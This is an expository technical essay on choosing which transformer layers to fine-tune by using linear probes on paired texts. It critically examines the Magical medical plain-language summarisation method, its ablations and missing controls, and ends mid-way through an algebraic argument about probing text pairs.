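# Using linear probes on paired texts to choose which transformer layers to fine-tune

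## Background: layers, probes, adapters and two meanings of semantic consistency

Fine-tuning means continuing to train an already trained language model on a smaller, more specialised set of texts. The model is a stack of layers, usually a few dozen, and fine-tuning can change all or only some of them. People often train all of them. Some researchers instead look for the layers that matter for the task and train only those, which takes less compute and may preserve more of what the model could already do.

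One way to choose which layers to fine-tune uses pairs of texts. The researcher collects some pairs that have the same meaning and some that don't, runs them through the model, and records the numbers that each layer computes. For each layer, the researcher then fits a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses that layer's numbers to tell the two kinds of pair apart. The researcher fine-tunes the layers where the probe does best. *Magical* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) chooses layers this way for a system that rewrites medical texts in plain language. *Enhancing Semantic Consistency of Large Language Models through Model Editing* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar procedure to pick out smaller components inside the layers, then edits their outputs directly.

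### The residual stream

A transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. That list has hundreds of entries in small models and can run to tens of thousands in large ones. The vectors then pass through the layers. Each layer has two parts: attention, which moves information from one token's position to another's, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on each position by itself. Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each computes something from it and adds the result back in. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) puts the whole update in one line, which in slightly simpler notation is

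hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

Here hₗ is the vector at one position after layer l, aₗ is what attention contributed and mₗ is what the MLP contributed. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the layers so far have added. They think of it as a communication channel that every layer reads from and writes to, and that does no processing of its own. What one layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. They saw hints that some neurons cancel information by reading it and writing out its negative.

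A transformer's residual stream has the same width at every layer, so a researcher can copy out the vector at any depth (the activation, or hidden state) and analyse it with the same tool. The results need careful interpretation, because information can remain in the stream long after a layer adds it. If a probe can read a fact at layer 20, layer 6 may have put it there. The probe finds where information is available, which may be many layers after the model computed it.

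A late layer also cannot read an early layer's output directly. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) points out that layer 30 has access only to the running total, so whatever layer 3 contributed has to remain recoverable after every addition in between. Newer "attention residual" designs remove this restriction by letting each part of a layer draw on a weighted mixture of all earlier outputs, so these models no longer have a single running total to read.

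"The activation at a layer" is also ambiguous, because a researcher can copy the stream after the whole layer, or only the output of attention or of the MLP. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) reports more than 144,000 probe evaluations on vision and language models. Compared with probing the final layer's stream, choosing the best combination of layer and module gave substantially larger gains than choosing the best layer but always reading the stream. A ranking of layers therefore depends partly on where in each layer the activations are read.

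Each layer produces one vector per token, but a simple probe takes a single vector for the whole text. Some researchers average the vectors over all positions. Others, including Yang and colleagues, use only the last token's vector, because in a typical language model each position receives information only from the positions before it, so only the last has access to the whole text.

### The linear probe and the layer curve

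For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe is this formula:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The vector h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The probe multiplies each entry of h by its weight, sums the products and adds b, and the sigmoid function σ converts the result into a probability p between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until p is high for examples labelled "yes" and low for those labelled "no", while the language model stays frozen. The relevant accuracy is on held-out examples, which played no part in fitting w and b, because a probe with thousands of weights can easily memorise a small training set. Held-out accuracy is the usual measure of decodability, which is how well one can predict the property from the activations.

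Why something so primitive? Because a powerful classifier could work the property out for itself from almost any layer, and the result would then be a fact about the classifier. A linear probe can only weigh and add. If it succeeds, the layers below have already done most of the work. (With two texts there is the further question of how to combine their vectors into one h, and the options are not equivalent.)

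Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the practice of fitting one such probe at every layer. They compared the probes to thermometers placed throughout a machine, which take readings without affecting it. Their probes had more than two classes, so they used the softmax function, the multi-class version of the sigmoid. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the general idea to work from 2015 on fixed word vectors, and notes that several language-processing groups arrived at a similar method at about the same time as Alain and Bengio.

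A layer curve plots the held-out accuracy of probes against layer depth. In Alain and Bengio's best-known example, the image classifier ResNet-50, a probe on the raw input got 99% of images wrong. The error fell to 94% after the first block of layers, 77% after the eighth, and 31% after the sixteenth and last, and it almost never rose from one block to the next.

When such a curve rises, the information about the label is becoming easier for a linear formula to extract. The total amount of that information can't increase, because the network computes every layer from the input. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion and a printout of the same image file as raw code. The printout contains the same information, but nobody would quickly recognize the lion in it. In a transformer, attention also moves information between positions, so a single token's vector can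 gain information with depth even though the full set of vectors cannot.

Curves for language models often look different from the ResNet curve. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) describes probes that sort questions into six levels of difficulty, so guessing would be right 16.7% of the time. The probes did far better than that even at the earliest layers, because a question's wording indicates its level. Accuracy then rose with depth and plateaued at a high level. A plateau makes it hard to select layers, since the "best five" may rank highest because of noise. Some researchers therefore report more than the peak. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), for instance, also gives the onset layer, which is the first at which accuracy reaches 60%, and the fraction of layers above that mark.

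### Adapters in some layers, or a loss in some layers

Having chosen layers, one still has to train them, and the standard cheap way is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. Most of a transformer's parameters sit in large weight matrices. Take one of them, W₀, which turns an input x into W₀x. LoRA freezes W₀ and adds a second path beside it:

h = W₀x + BAx

Here h is the output of this one matrix, not the whole residual stream. If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then A has r rows and k columns, and B has d rows and r columns, where the rank r is much smaller than d or k. Training changes only A and B. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, W₀ holds about 16.8 million numbers, while A and B at rank 16 hold about 131,000 in total. B starts as all zeros, so at the first step the adapted model behaves exactly like the original. After training, one can add BA into W₀ and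 run the model at its original speed. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the file saved for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

Hu and colleagues note that LoRA adapters can be attached to any subset of a model's weight matrices. In their experiments, they adapted the attention matrices and froze the MLPs. One can also choose which layers get adapters. In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) put rank-16 adapters into layers 15 to 19 of MedGemma-4B, a Google model that answers questions about medical images. These adapters had 4.38 million trainable parameters, about 0.1% of the model.

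Ordinary fine-tuning has one loss, which is computed at the model's output and measures how badly the model predicted the target text. Liao and colleagues add a contrastive loss, which they compute from activations inside their chosen layers, the ones where the probe did best. This second loss is lower when the model gives similar vectors to texts with the same meaning and dissimilar vectors to texts with different meanings.

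People describe both approaches as training the selected layers, but they restrict different things. With adapters only in layers 15 to 19, no weight outside those layers can change, although everything above layer 15 will receive different inputs. An extra loss at layer 20 restricts where the researcher takes the measurement, but its gradient will change any adapters in layers 1 to 19 unless the researcher blocks it. A good result for one approach is therefore weak evidence for the other.

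### Meaning match and answer consistency

Both Liao and colleagues and Yang and colleagues say that their probes concern "semantic consistency". They mean different things by it.

Liao and colleagues pair an expert text with a plain-language text and label the pair "yes" if the second is the simplified version of the first and "no" if it belongs to some other text. This report calls that property meaning match, and it depends only on the two texts. Yang and colleagues start from pairs of prompts that mean the same, run the model on both, and label each pair by whether the two answers agree. This report calls that property answer consistency, and it depends on which model is run. A meaning-match probe would have nothing to learn from Yang and colleagues' data, because every pair would be labeled "yes".

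*Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed research from 2019 on and found that the field has no agreed definition of consistency and that some of the definitions in use contradict each other. One of the most widely used definitions is behavioural and requires that a model f satisfy f(X) = f(Y) whenever X and Y mean the same thing.

Two questions can have the same meaning and still get different answers from a model. Sadanandan and Behzadan showed MedGemma-4B a chest X-ray and asked "Is there pleural effusion?" (fluid around the lung), and the model strongly favoured yes. When they asked "Is pleural fluid present?" about the same X-ray, it leaned slightly towards no.

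If the second question is instead "Is there a pneumothorax?" (a collapsed lung), the two questions ask about different conditions. When Sadanandan and Behzadan trained the model only to give paraphrases the same answer, it learned to say yes to every question, whatever the image. It therefore gives the same answer to both questions in this new pair. This is agreement rather than answer consistency, which applies only to pairs with the same meaning. The model also passes every consistency test on real paraphrases, although its accuracy is no better than chance. The training produced a useful model only after they added a second loss term that rewarded correct answers.

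### How researchers measure answer consistency

The most direct measure is the flip rate, the share of cases in which rewording changes the answer. It can be calculated per pair of question and paraphrase, or per question. In their layer 15 to 19 experiments, Sadanandan and Behzadan compare a question with one paraphrase at a time and count a flip when the preference for yes over no changes sign. They also record how far the preference moved, because a model can come very close to flipping without doing so. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026), a benchmark of 26,850 chest X-ray questions with 92,856 paraphrases, counts a question as flipped if at least one paraphrase gets a different answer from the original. The per-question rate can be much higher than the per-pair rate. If each of five paraphrases had an independent 5% chance of flipping the answer, the rate would be 5% per pair and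 about 23% per question.

Flip rates across nine models ranged from 3% to 37%, but a low rate isn't always a good sign. On one set of questions, MedGemma-27B flipped on 9.4% and the smaller MedGemma-4B on 18.2%. With a blank grey image in place of the X-ray, the larger model still gave the same answer as before 85% of the time, compared with 66% for the smaller one. Some of the larger model's consistency therefore probably came from relying less on the image.

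The other common measure is the spread of accuracy over rewordings. Yang and colleagues run a whole test set under several phrasings of the same instruction and take the standard deviation of the accuracies. For the chat version of Llama 2 7B on a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy averaged 46.4% with a standard deviation of 10.6 points. Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, calculates the spread for each question over three wordings, averages these spreads, and takes the negative logarithm so that higher is better. Choi's version is safer because changes on individual questions can cancel out in the accuracy of a whole test set. If a model gets only the first half of a test right under one wording and only the second half right under another, accuracy is 50% both times and the spread over the whole test set is zero, even though every question has changed from right to wrong or back.

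Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models from 2025 and earlier on four sets of factual and mathematical questions, with no randomness in word choice. Average accuracy typically moved by only 0 to 5 points under paraphrase, but up to 23% of questions changed grade between the original wording and the majority of paraphrases, and up to 47% of paraphrase sets contained conflicting results. For GPT-3.5 on one factual set, accuracy by majority vote fell by 2.3 points, while 22% of the questions changed grade. These figures may understate inconsistency on the factual sets, because answers are graded as "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted", so two different wrong answers count as agreement.

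*Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) scores a model by the share of paraphrases that receive its most common answer, without using grades. This measures self-agreement, as the paper notes, so a model that gives the same wrong answer to every paraphrase gets a perfect score.

### The inference from probe to training

What connects a probe's accuracy to a decision about training? Usually nobody writes the argument out in full, but it has to go roughly like this:

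1. A probe predicts the property accurately from the activations at a certain layer, so the information is there.
2. The information is there, so the model uses it there.
3. The model uses it there, so training there works best.

Yang and colleagues explicitly assume that if a probe can predict from a component's activations whether the model's answers will agree, that component is a cause of the inconsistency.

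Step 1 is almost true by definition if it claims only that a layer contains some information. But two texts with the same meaning usually share names, numbers and technical terms, so a probe that detects shared vocabulary will score well without detecting meaning. To help choose layers, the step must also distinguish the chosen layers from their neighbours, which is hard because the residual stream carries most of its contents from one layer to the next.

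Step 2 goes from decodability to functional relevance, that is, whether the model's output depends on the information the probe reads. Belinkov regards the gap between the two as a main limitation of probing. The probe is trained separately from the model, so its success shows that the activations correlate with a property, but not that the model uses that property to make its predictions. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) fitted 7,744 probes to models doing arithmetic and could read the carried digits well, but explicitly declined to conclude that the model's calculation uses the directions the probes had found.

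Step 3 is the least obvious step and the one that costs money if it is wrong. A layer where sameness of meaning is already easy to detect might have the least left to learn. The fault might lie in later layers, where the model fails to use this information, or in earlier layers, where its representations of the two wordings first diverge. Sadanandan and Behzadan chose layers 15 to 19 because they had found a feature at layer 17 that affected the answers, but they then found that adapters in the early layers stabilized the model's preferences more.

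The method could also work even if the argument for it fails. Probing often selects layers in the middle of a model, and these might be good layers to train for reasons unrelated to paired texts. A test therefore needs at least a random-layer control, which applies the same training to the same number of randomly chosen layers, rather than only a comparison with no training.

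## A complete case: choosing layers for rewriting medical texts in plain language

The organisation Cochrane publishes reviews of medical evidence with an abstract for experts and a summary in plain language. One review compares ways of taking blood from newborn babies. Its abstract gives standardised mean differences and confidence intervals for pain scores. Its summary explains that drawing blood from a vein, when done by a trained practitioner, causes less pain than pricking the heel, and that a sweet solution given beforehand reduces the pain further. Liao and colleagues fine-tune language models to produce such summaries from such abstracts.

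A fluent summary can still misstate medical findings. A model fine-tuned with ordinary LoRA adapters wrote that the sweet solution does not reduce the pain of a heel prick, although the abstract implies that it does. The researchers' system, Magical, got this right. Its training includes the contrastive loss, which pulls matching texts together in the layers the probe selects.

### Three collections and one shared matrix

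Liao and colleagues used three public collections of paired texts. Cochrane has 3,979 pairs for training and 480 for testing, the life-sciences journal eLife has 4,587 and 241, and PLOS Genetics has 4,000 and 300. The collections have different house styles. Some plain versions mostly cut material, while others add background to explain technical terms.

These differences affected training. The researchers compared one rank-24 adapter trained on all three collections with three rank-8 adapters, each trained on one collection, with the same total number of parameters. They scored the outputs with ROUGE-1, which measures how many single words a generated text shares with a human-written reference, on a scale from 0 to 100. For Llama 3.1 8B, replacing the shared adapter with separate ones raised the score from 41.98 to 47.55 on PLOS Genetics and from 48.25 to 49.40 on eLife, but lowered it from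 41.32 to 40.19 on Cochrane.

Magical shares half of the adapter and separates the other half. Where ordinary LoRA adds BAx to a frozen matrix's output, Magical computes

y = W₀x + α₁B₁Ax + α₂B₂Ax + α₃B₃Ax

All collections share one A, and each has its own B. For a Cochrane text, α₁ is 1 and the other two α values are 0, so only B₁ has an effect. In the main experiments the researchers set these values by hand, so the model always used the right B. When they deliberately set them wrong for up to 40% of the texts, Magical still scored higher than plain LoRA.

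A is meant to handle content and B style. At rank 8, A compresses each input vector, which has thousands of entries, into eight numbers, and B can work only with those eight. The contrastive loss acts on A because if A gives nearly the same eight numbers for an expert text and its plain version, it has presumably kept the content they share and dropped the differences in style.

### The probe and its missing details

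To choose layers, Liao and colleagues build a second dataset from the same texts, with matching pairs as positive examples and mismatched pairs as negative ones. For the review on blood sampling, a negative example might pair the abstract with a summary of a review on a quite different treatment. (Such a pair shares few technical words, so a probe may not need to detect meaning to spot it.)

They randomly assign four fifths of the pairs to training and the rest to testing. They then fit one linear classifier per layer, rank the layers by accuracy on the test pairs, and keep the best K. K is 16 for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and 32 for Llama 3.2 3B.

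So far the procedure is simple, but the paper's formula for the probe is puzzling:

pₗ(x*) = σ(⟨θ₀→ₗ, x*⟩)

Here x* is the pair of texts, and the angle brackets mean an inner product, the same multiply-and-add step as w·h in an ordinary probe. The paper defines θ₀→ₗ as the parameters of the model's first l layers, but this can't be literally right. An inner product needs two lists of numbers of the same length, while x* is text and several layers have hundreds of millions of parameters or more. The formula presumably means that the model runs the pair through its first l layers and a linear classifier is then applied to the resulting activation.

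Several choices are still open. The model could take both texts as one input or each separately. The probe could use the last token or an average over all tokens, from either the residual stream or the output of one part of the layer. The number of negative pairs for each positive pair is also undecided.

The most likely answers come from two earlier papers that used almost the same method. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) wanted to make a model answer more truthfully. They joined each question to a true or false answer, ran the joined text through the model, and took activations at the last token. They also split the data 4:1, fitted a classifier of the form σ(⟨θ, x⟩) at each location, and kept the K locations with the highest held-out accuracy. In their formula, θ is the list of probe weights and x is the activation, so the inner product makes sense. Wang,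 Chen and colleagues (2024) used the same method in *Adaptive Activation Steering*, with the same joined texts and last token. Five of Magical's six authors also worked on that paper.

So Magical's probe probably reads the last token of one long input that contains the expert text and then the plain text. The notation for the pair, two texts in square brackets separated by a semicolon, fits this interpretation but doesn't prove it. Anyone repeating the method should take these details from the code that Liao and colleagues released. Whether the texts share an input matters a lot, because attention can then compare them before the probe reads anything. If the model processes them separately and the probe gets the two vectors side by side, a linear formula has very little ability to detect a match.

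Magical also differs from the older work in probing whole layers, whereas Li and colleagues probed attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer. They read each head's output before it was added to the residual stream, so a head could score well only if its own output contained the information. Many heads did no better than chance, while the best, the 18th head in layer 14 of the original 7B LLaMA, reached 83.3% accuracy. Differences this large make heads easier to rank. Probing whole layers is less likely to show such differences if the probe reads the residual stream, because each layer passes on most of what earlier layers wrote.

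The older method also intervened at the locations it had probed. Li and colleagues pushed the outputs of the chosen heads in a "truthful" direction while the model generated text, and truthfulness in Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA, rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. Magical instead uses the ranking to decide where to apply a training loss, so the success of steering is weak evidence for Magical's approach.

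### The contrastive loss

The loss compares an expert text with several plain texts at once, only one of which is its own plain version. In its standard form it is

L(x) = −log [ Σ exp(sim(x, x′)/τ) over x′ in χ⁺ ÷ Σ exp(sim(x, x′)/τ) over x′ in χ⁺ and χ⁻ ]

- x is the representation of the expert text after matrix A has compressed it.
- χ⁺ is the set of positive examples, here the matching plain version, and χ⁻ is the set of negative examples, the plain versions of other texts. Each x′ is the representation of one of these.
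- sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.
- τ, the temperature, controls how strongly differences in similarity count. A smaller τ makes the loss concentrate on the negatives that are most similar to x. Liao and colleagues set it to 0.5.

The fraction is the match's share of the total, so it lies between 0 and 1. As the share rises, the loss falls. Suppose the matching text has a similarity of 0.8 and two other texts have similarities of 0.2 and 0. The match's share is about 67%, and the loss is 0.41. If the similarity of 0.2 were 0.8 instead, the match's share would drop to 45% and the loss would rise to 0.79. Training can lower the loss by moving the match closer or by moving the other texts away.

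The paper almost certainly misprints the fraction's numerator by placing τ inside the similarity function, where it divides the vector x′. Cosine similarity ignores a vector's length, so τ would have no effect there. As printed, with τ = 0.5, the loss would start pushing matching texts apart once the match's share passed one half.

When Magical writes a summary, it receives only the expert text, so normal training never produces a representation of the plain text as an input. Magical therefore encodes the plain texts separately, using the version of A from the previous training step, and stores the results as targets for the current step. The targets are always one step out of date, which probably does little harm.

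Training adds the contrastive loss, with a weight of 0.3 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.5 for the other two models, to the usual loss on the generated text. The paper doesn't specify which tokens the representations come from, or whether the loss applies to every A in a chosen layer or only some.

If the likely reading of the probe is right, the probe tests whether the model detects that two texts in one input match, while the loss measures how similar their compressed representations are when the model processes them separately. A layer could be very good at comparing texts in the same input and still represent each one in a way that depends heavily on its style. The layers that do best on the probe may therefore not be the ones where the contrastive loss helps.

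### Every layer has an adapter

Liao and colleagues write that they apply customised LoRA fine-tuning "specifically to those layers" that the probe selects, which suggests that the other layers have no adapters. Elsewhere they write that the contrastive loss applies specifically to the selected layers, which is a much weaker restriction. We can work out which is true from their parameter counts.

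Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has seven large weight matrices, four in attention and three in the MLP. For a matrix with k inputs and d outputs, a rank-8 adapter has 8k numbers in A and 8d numbers in B. Across the seven matrices, the inputs add up to 38,912 and the outputs to 43,008, so one layer needs 311,296 numbers for its A matrices and 344,064 for one set of B matrices. All 32 layers together need about 9.96 million numbers for the A matrices and 11.01 million for one set of B matrices.

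Three separate adapters would therefore have 3 × (9.96 + 11.01) = 62.9 million parameters, and one shared A with three Bs would have 9.96 + 3 × 11.01 = 43.0 million. The paper gives 62 million and 42 million, which are the same figures rounded down. If only the 16 selected layers had adapters, Magical would have just 21.5 million. The same calculation works for the other two models:

| Model | Layers | Three separate adapters, calculated | Reported | One A and three Bs, calculated | Reported |
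|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 36.5M | 36M | 24.5M | 24M |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 62.9M | 62M | 43.0M | 42M |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 60.6M | 60M | 42.4M | 42M |

In a further experiment, the researchers kept the trained A frozen and trained only a new B on a fourth collection of medical texts. They list 11 million parameters for this B and 20 million for a complete single adapter, which is again what one would expect with adapters in all 32 layers.

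Magical trains adapters in every layer, and the probe decides only where the contrastive loss applies. That loss can also change adapters in layers below the selected ones. Sharing A gives Magical about a third fewer trainable parameters than three separate adapters would have, but selecting layers doesn't reduce the number further.

### How the whole system performed

Magical had the highest ROUGE-1 score on all three collections with all three models. For Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 45.71 on Cochrane, 50.44 on eLife and 48.77 on PLOS Genetics. The best scores from the four LoRA variants in the main comparison were 43.30, 49.40 and 47.55. Fine-tuning all 8 billion parameters gave 43.20, 48.76 and 44.81.

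Human readers and two language models acting as judges also preferred Magical's texts. Liao and colleagues showed two experts in medical data analysis 60 expert texts, each with a version from plain LoRA and one from Magical, without revealing which was which. On each collection, each expert's average rating was 7.40 to 8.60 for Magical and 6.90 to 7.10 for LoRA.

The design also seems to work for legal texts. Magical beat the other LoRA variants on nearly every measure when summarising court cases from three collections.

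All of this is decent evidence that Magical is a good system. But the probe is only one of several differences between Magical and its competitors, so to see what the layer selection adds, we need the experiments that removed or changed one part at a time.

### What the layer selection contributes

These experiments used Llama 3.1 8B. The first three columns below give ROUGE-1 scores, and the last gives the average BLEU score across the three collections. BLEU rewards matching sequences of words as well as single words.

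| Version | Cochrane | eLife | PLOS Genetics | Average BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Magical, contrastive loss in the best 16 layers | 45.71 | 50.44 | 48.77 | 12.40 |
| Contrastive loss in the best 8 layers | 44.74 | 49.28 | 48.76 | 12.05 |
| Contrastive loss in the best 24 layers | 45.11 | 49.77 | 48.25 | 12.15 |
| Contrastive loss in the best 32 layers | 44.02 | 49.37 | 48.49 | 11.44 |
| "Without layer selection" | 41.41 | 49.83 | 47.97 | 10.79 |
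| No contrastive loss | 45.09 | 49.67 | 48.35 | 11.57 |
| One B instead of three | 41.32 | 48.25 | 41.98 | 9.04 |
| Learned router instead of the switch | 41.77 | 47.76 | 41.01 | 8.42 |

Liao and colleagues compare the full system with a version that has no layer selection and applies the contrastive loss to every layer. Without layer selection, ROUGE-1 falls by 1.90 points on average, mostly because of a 4.30-point drop on Cochrane. They conclude that not all layers handle meaning, and that applying the loss to every layer may damage the model's other functions.

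Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so the "best 32" are all of them, and this version should be identical to the one without layer selection. The two score 44.02 and 41.41 on Cochrane, a difference of 2.6 points. On eLife and PLOS Genetics they differ by about half a point, with each version ahead on one.

These may be two training runs with the same settings, in which case the difference shows how much results vary by chance. Or the settings may have differed in some way that the paper doesn't describe, in which case at least one of the two runs is a poor test of layer selection. With the 32-layer version as the comparison, the average benefit of selecting 16 layers shrinks from 1.90 points to 1.01.

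Knowing how much repeated runs usually differ would help, but the tables contain no standard deviations or error bars. In the checklist that accompanies the paper, the researchers answer "yes" to the question about statistical significance and say that they tested their results multiple times.

The results without the contrastive loss make the problem worse. Every layer has an adapter, so the probe can affect the result only through this loss, and removing the loss is the same as selecting no layers. The full system improves on that version by 0.62 points on Cochrane, 0.77 on eLife and 0.42 on PLOS Genetics. The gains on eLife and PLOS Genetics are about as large as the differences between the two supposedly identical versions on those datasets, and the gain on Cochrane is much smaller than the difference there.

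The layers with the best probe accuracy don't seem to be the most useful ones for ROUGE-1, because applying the contrastive loss to only the top eight doesn't give most of the benefit. Compared with training without that loss, using the top eight scores slightly worse on Cochrane and eLife and slightly better on PLOS Genetics. Using the top 24 makes almost no difference on any of the three collections. The top 16 is the only setting that improves the score on all three.

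The BLEU scores favor the method more. Applying the contrastive loss to the top 8, 16 or 24 layers beats using no contrastive loss on all three collections, while applying it to all 32 layers is slightly worse on average. This is roughly what we would expect if the loss helps some layers and hurts others. It's the paper's best evidence for restricting the loss to some of the layers, although it can't show that a probe is needed to find them.

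The researchers also don't explain how they chose 16 layers. They describe only training and test sets, and report the scores for different values of K. If they picked the value that did best on the test sets, at least part of the advantage of 16 layers comes from choosing it after seeing the results. With five options (counting zero) and differences of around a point, this could account for a good part of the gain.

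Most of Magical's lead does not depend on the probe. On this model, the full system scores an average of 2.6 ROUGE-1 points higher than three separate LoRA adapters. Without the contrastive loss, the only part that uses the probe, it still scores 2.0 points higher.

### The 3B model and a repeated row

The setting for Llama 3.2 3B is stranger, because the researchers list K = 32 for a model with only 28 layers. The parameter counts confirm that it has 28, since three separate adapters come to 36 million parameters and would come to 41.7 million with 32 layers. Either K = 32 is a mistake or it means that the researchers applied the contrastive loss to every layer.

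If they did use every layer, Magical's largest lead came on the one model where the probe excluded no layers, which weakens the claim that selection matters. Its lead over the best of the four LoRA variants averages 3.2 points of ROUGE-1 on this model, compared with 1.6 on Llama 3.1 8B and 1.7 on Qwen2.5-7B. The LoRA variants may have been weaker on this smaller model, so the result wouldn't prove that selection is useless. But only two of the three models could count as examples of layer selection.

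The version with a single B scores 6.79 points below full Magical on PLOS Genetics, but this comparison changes more than the number of B matrices. All twelve of the single-B scores (four measures on three collections) are identical to those of the plain rank-24 LoRA adapter from the preliminary experiment, so the researchers seem to have reused that row. Plain LoRA also has no contrastive loss and three times Magical's rank.

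The same twelve scores appear in the preliminary experiment as the result for Qwen2.5-7B. Two different models would not agree to two decimal places on twelve scores, so at least one row must be a copying error. This doesn't directly affect the layer selection, and there is other evidence that separate B matrices help, but the tables need checking before anyone relies on a difference of half a point.

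### Controls that are missing

The most important missing experiment is a control with 16 layers picked at random. Liao and colleagues compare their 16 layers with larger and smaller selections from the same ranking, but the choice of layers may not explain why 16 did better than 32. Applying the contrastive loss to half as many layers may simply weaken it, and lowering its weight on all 32 might have had the same effect.

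This control would be hard for the probe to beat, because 16 layers picked at random from 32 will include, on average, 8 of the probe's 16. Any difference in results would then have to come from the other 8 layers in each selection. Results seem to vary so much that the comparison would need several random draws, with several training runs for each.

Wang and colleagues, from the same group, had earlier run a related check by comparing their truthfulness method with random steering. On a score that combines how truthful and how informative the answers are, random steering reached 23.7, almost the same as the 23.1 without steering, while their method reached 42.3. Magical has no such comparison for its layers.

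The paper also doesn't plot probe accuracy by layer or list the chosen layers or their accuracies. A reader therefore can't tell whether the probe found a clear group of layers, or whether accuracies were so similar that the ranking was mostly noise. Keeping 16 of 32 layers puts the cutoff between the 16th and 17th best. If the researchers used all their training pairs as positives, with an equal number of negatives, the held-out fifth would contain about 5,000 pairs, and an accuracy near 90% would have a standard error of about 0.4 points. If many layers had similar accuracies, the 16th and 17th could easily differ by less than that.

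Other work gives a rough idea of what the curve might look like. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Semantic Abstraction in Biomedical Texts*, Gourisetty, Mohanty and colleagues studied how four biomedical language models, including BioBERT and BioGPT, represent technical and plain-language abstracts with the same meaning. The representations of the two versions converged in the middle-to-late layers. Magical may well have selected a similar region with its probe, but it used different models, Llama and Qwen, and a different measurement.

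### Whether the meaning survives

Magical's contrastive loss is meant to preserve meaning. Liao and colleagues chose one MLP at random and plotted its representations of expert texts and generated plain texts. The two groups were clearly separate under ordinary LoRA and overlapped much more with the contrastive loss. Liao and colleagues also found that a randomly chosen matrix A mapped expert and plain texts into a shared space. These results confirm that training made the representations more similar, which the loss directly rewards, but they don't show that the summaries are more accurate.

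ROUGE-1 and BLEU can't establish whether a rewrite is accurate, because they count the words it shares with a reference text. The false sentence about the heel prick differs from a true one mainly by the words "does not", so an error that could mislead a parent barely lowers the ROUGE-1 score. In *Towards Understanding LLM-Generated Biomedical Lay Summaries*, Salvi, Panigrahi and colleagues found that human and automatic assessments of plain-language versions of medical abstracts do not always agree.

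The researchers did use one measure closer to meaning. BERTScore compares texts using a language model's representations of their words, so a good paraphrase can score well. On Cochrane, Magical scored 90.79 and the best LoRA variant 89.03, and Magical also led by about two points on the other two collections. But the researchers report BERTScore only for complete systems, and the human ratings compare only the full Magical with plain LoRA. They never measured whether a contrastive loss in 16 chosen layers preserves meaning better than the same loss in all 32, or than no contrastive loss at all.

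## Mathematical analysis: what a linear probe can learn about a pair

A linear probe takes one list of numbers, so probing a pair of texts requires first turning the pair into a single list. Liao and colleagues do not specify how Magical does this. Simple algebra shows how much this choice affects what the probe can learn about the pair.

### Four ways to combine two texts

Suppose the model processes an expert text and a plain text in separate runs, and a given layer produces the vector x for the expert text and y for the plain text. The probe can use x and y in several ways. Alternatively, the researcher can join the texts and run them through the model once, which gives a single vector h.

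| Input to the probe | Score before the sigmoid |
|---|---|
| Joined text, one vector h | w·h + b |
| x and y side by side, as one list twice as long | w₁·x + w₂·y + b |
| Absolute differences and products, entry by entry | w₁·abs(x − y) + w₂·(x ∗ y) + b |
| Bilinear score | sum of Wₘₙxₘyₙ over all m and n, plus b |

The third input compares each entry of x with the corresponding entry of y. The bilinear score gives a weight to every product of an entry of x and an entry of y. Cosine similarity is a bilinear score with nothing to train. It scales both vectors to length 1, then adds up only the products of corresponding entries.

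A small example shows why the choice matters. Let each vector be a single number, +1 if the text reports that a treatment works and −1 if it reports that it doesn't, and call two texts a match if their numbers agree. The product xy is 1 for every match and −1 for every mismatch, so a probe on the product can classify every pair correctly. The absolute difference also works, since it is 0 for matches and 2 for mismatches. The ordinary difference x − y fails because it is 0 for matches and either 2 or −2 for mismatches, and no single threshold separates 0 from both. The ordinary difference is a weighted sum of the side-by-side inputs, with weights of 1 and −1.

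A bilinear score is the most flexible way to combine separate vectors, but with 4,096 entries per vector it needs 16.8 million weights, compared with 8,192 for a side-by-side probe. It can also miss information that one text carries alone. *Fine-Grained Object Recognition and Zero-Shot Learning in Remote Sensing Imagery* (2017) fixes this by adding a constant entry to both vectors, so that some of the products are the original entries.

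### Why side-by-side vectors fail

A side-by-side probe gives the pair of expert text i and plain text j the score

s(i,j) = u(i) + v(j) + b

where u(i) = w₁·xᵢ depends only on the expert text and v(j) = w₂·yⱼ only on the plain text. Now take two medical reviews, each with its own plain version. There are two matching pairs, (1,1) and (2,2), and two mismatched pairs, (1,2) and (2,1). Adding up the scores gives

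s(1,1) + s(2,2) = u(1) + u(2) + v(1) + v(2) + 2b = s(1,2) + s(2,1)

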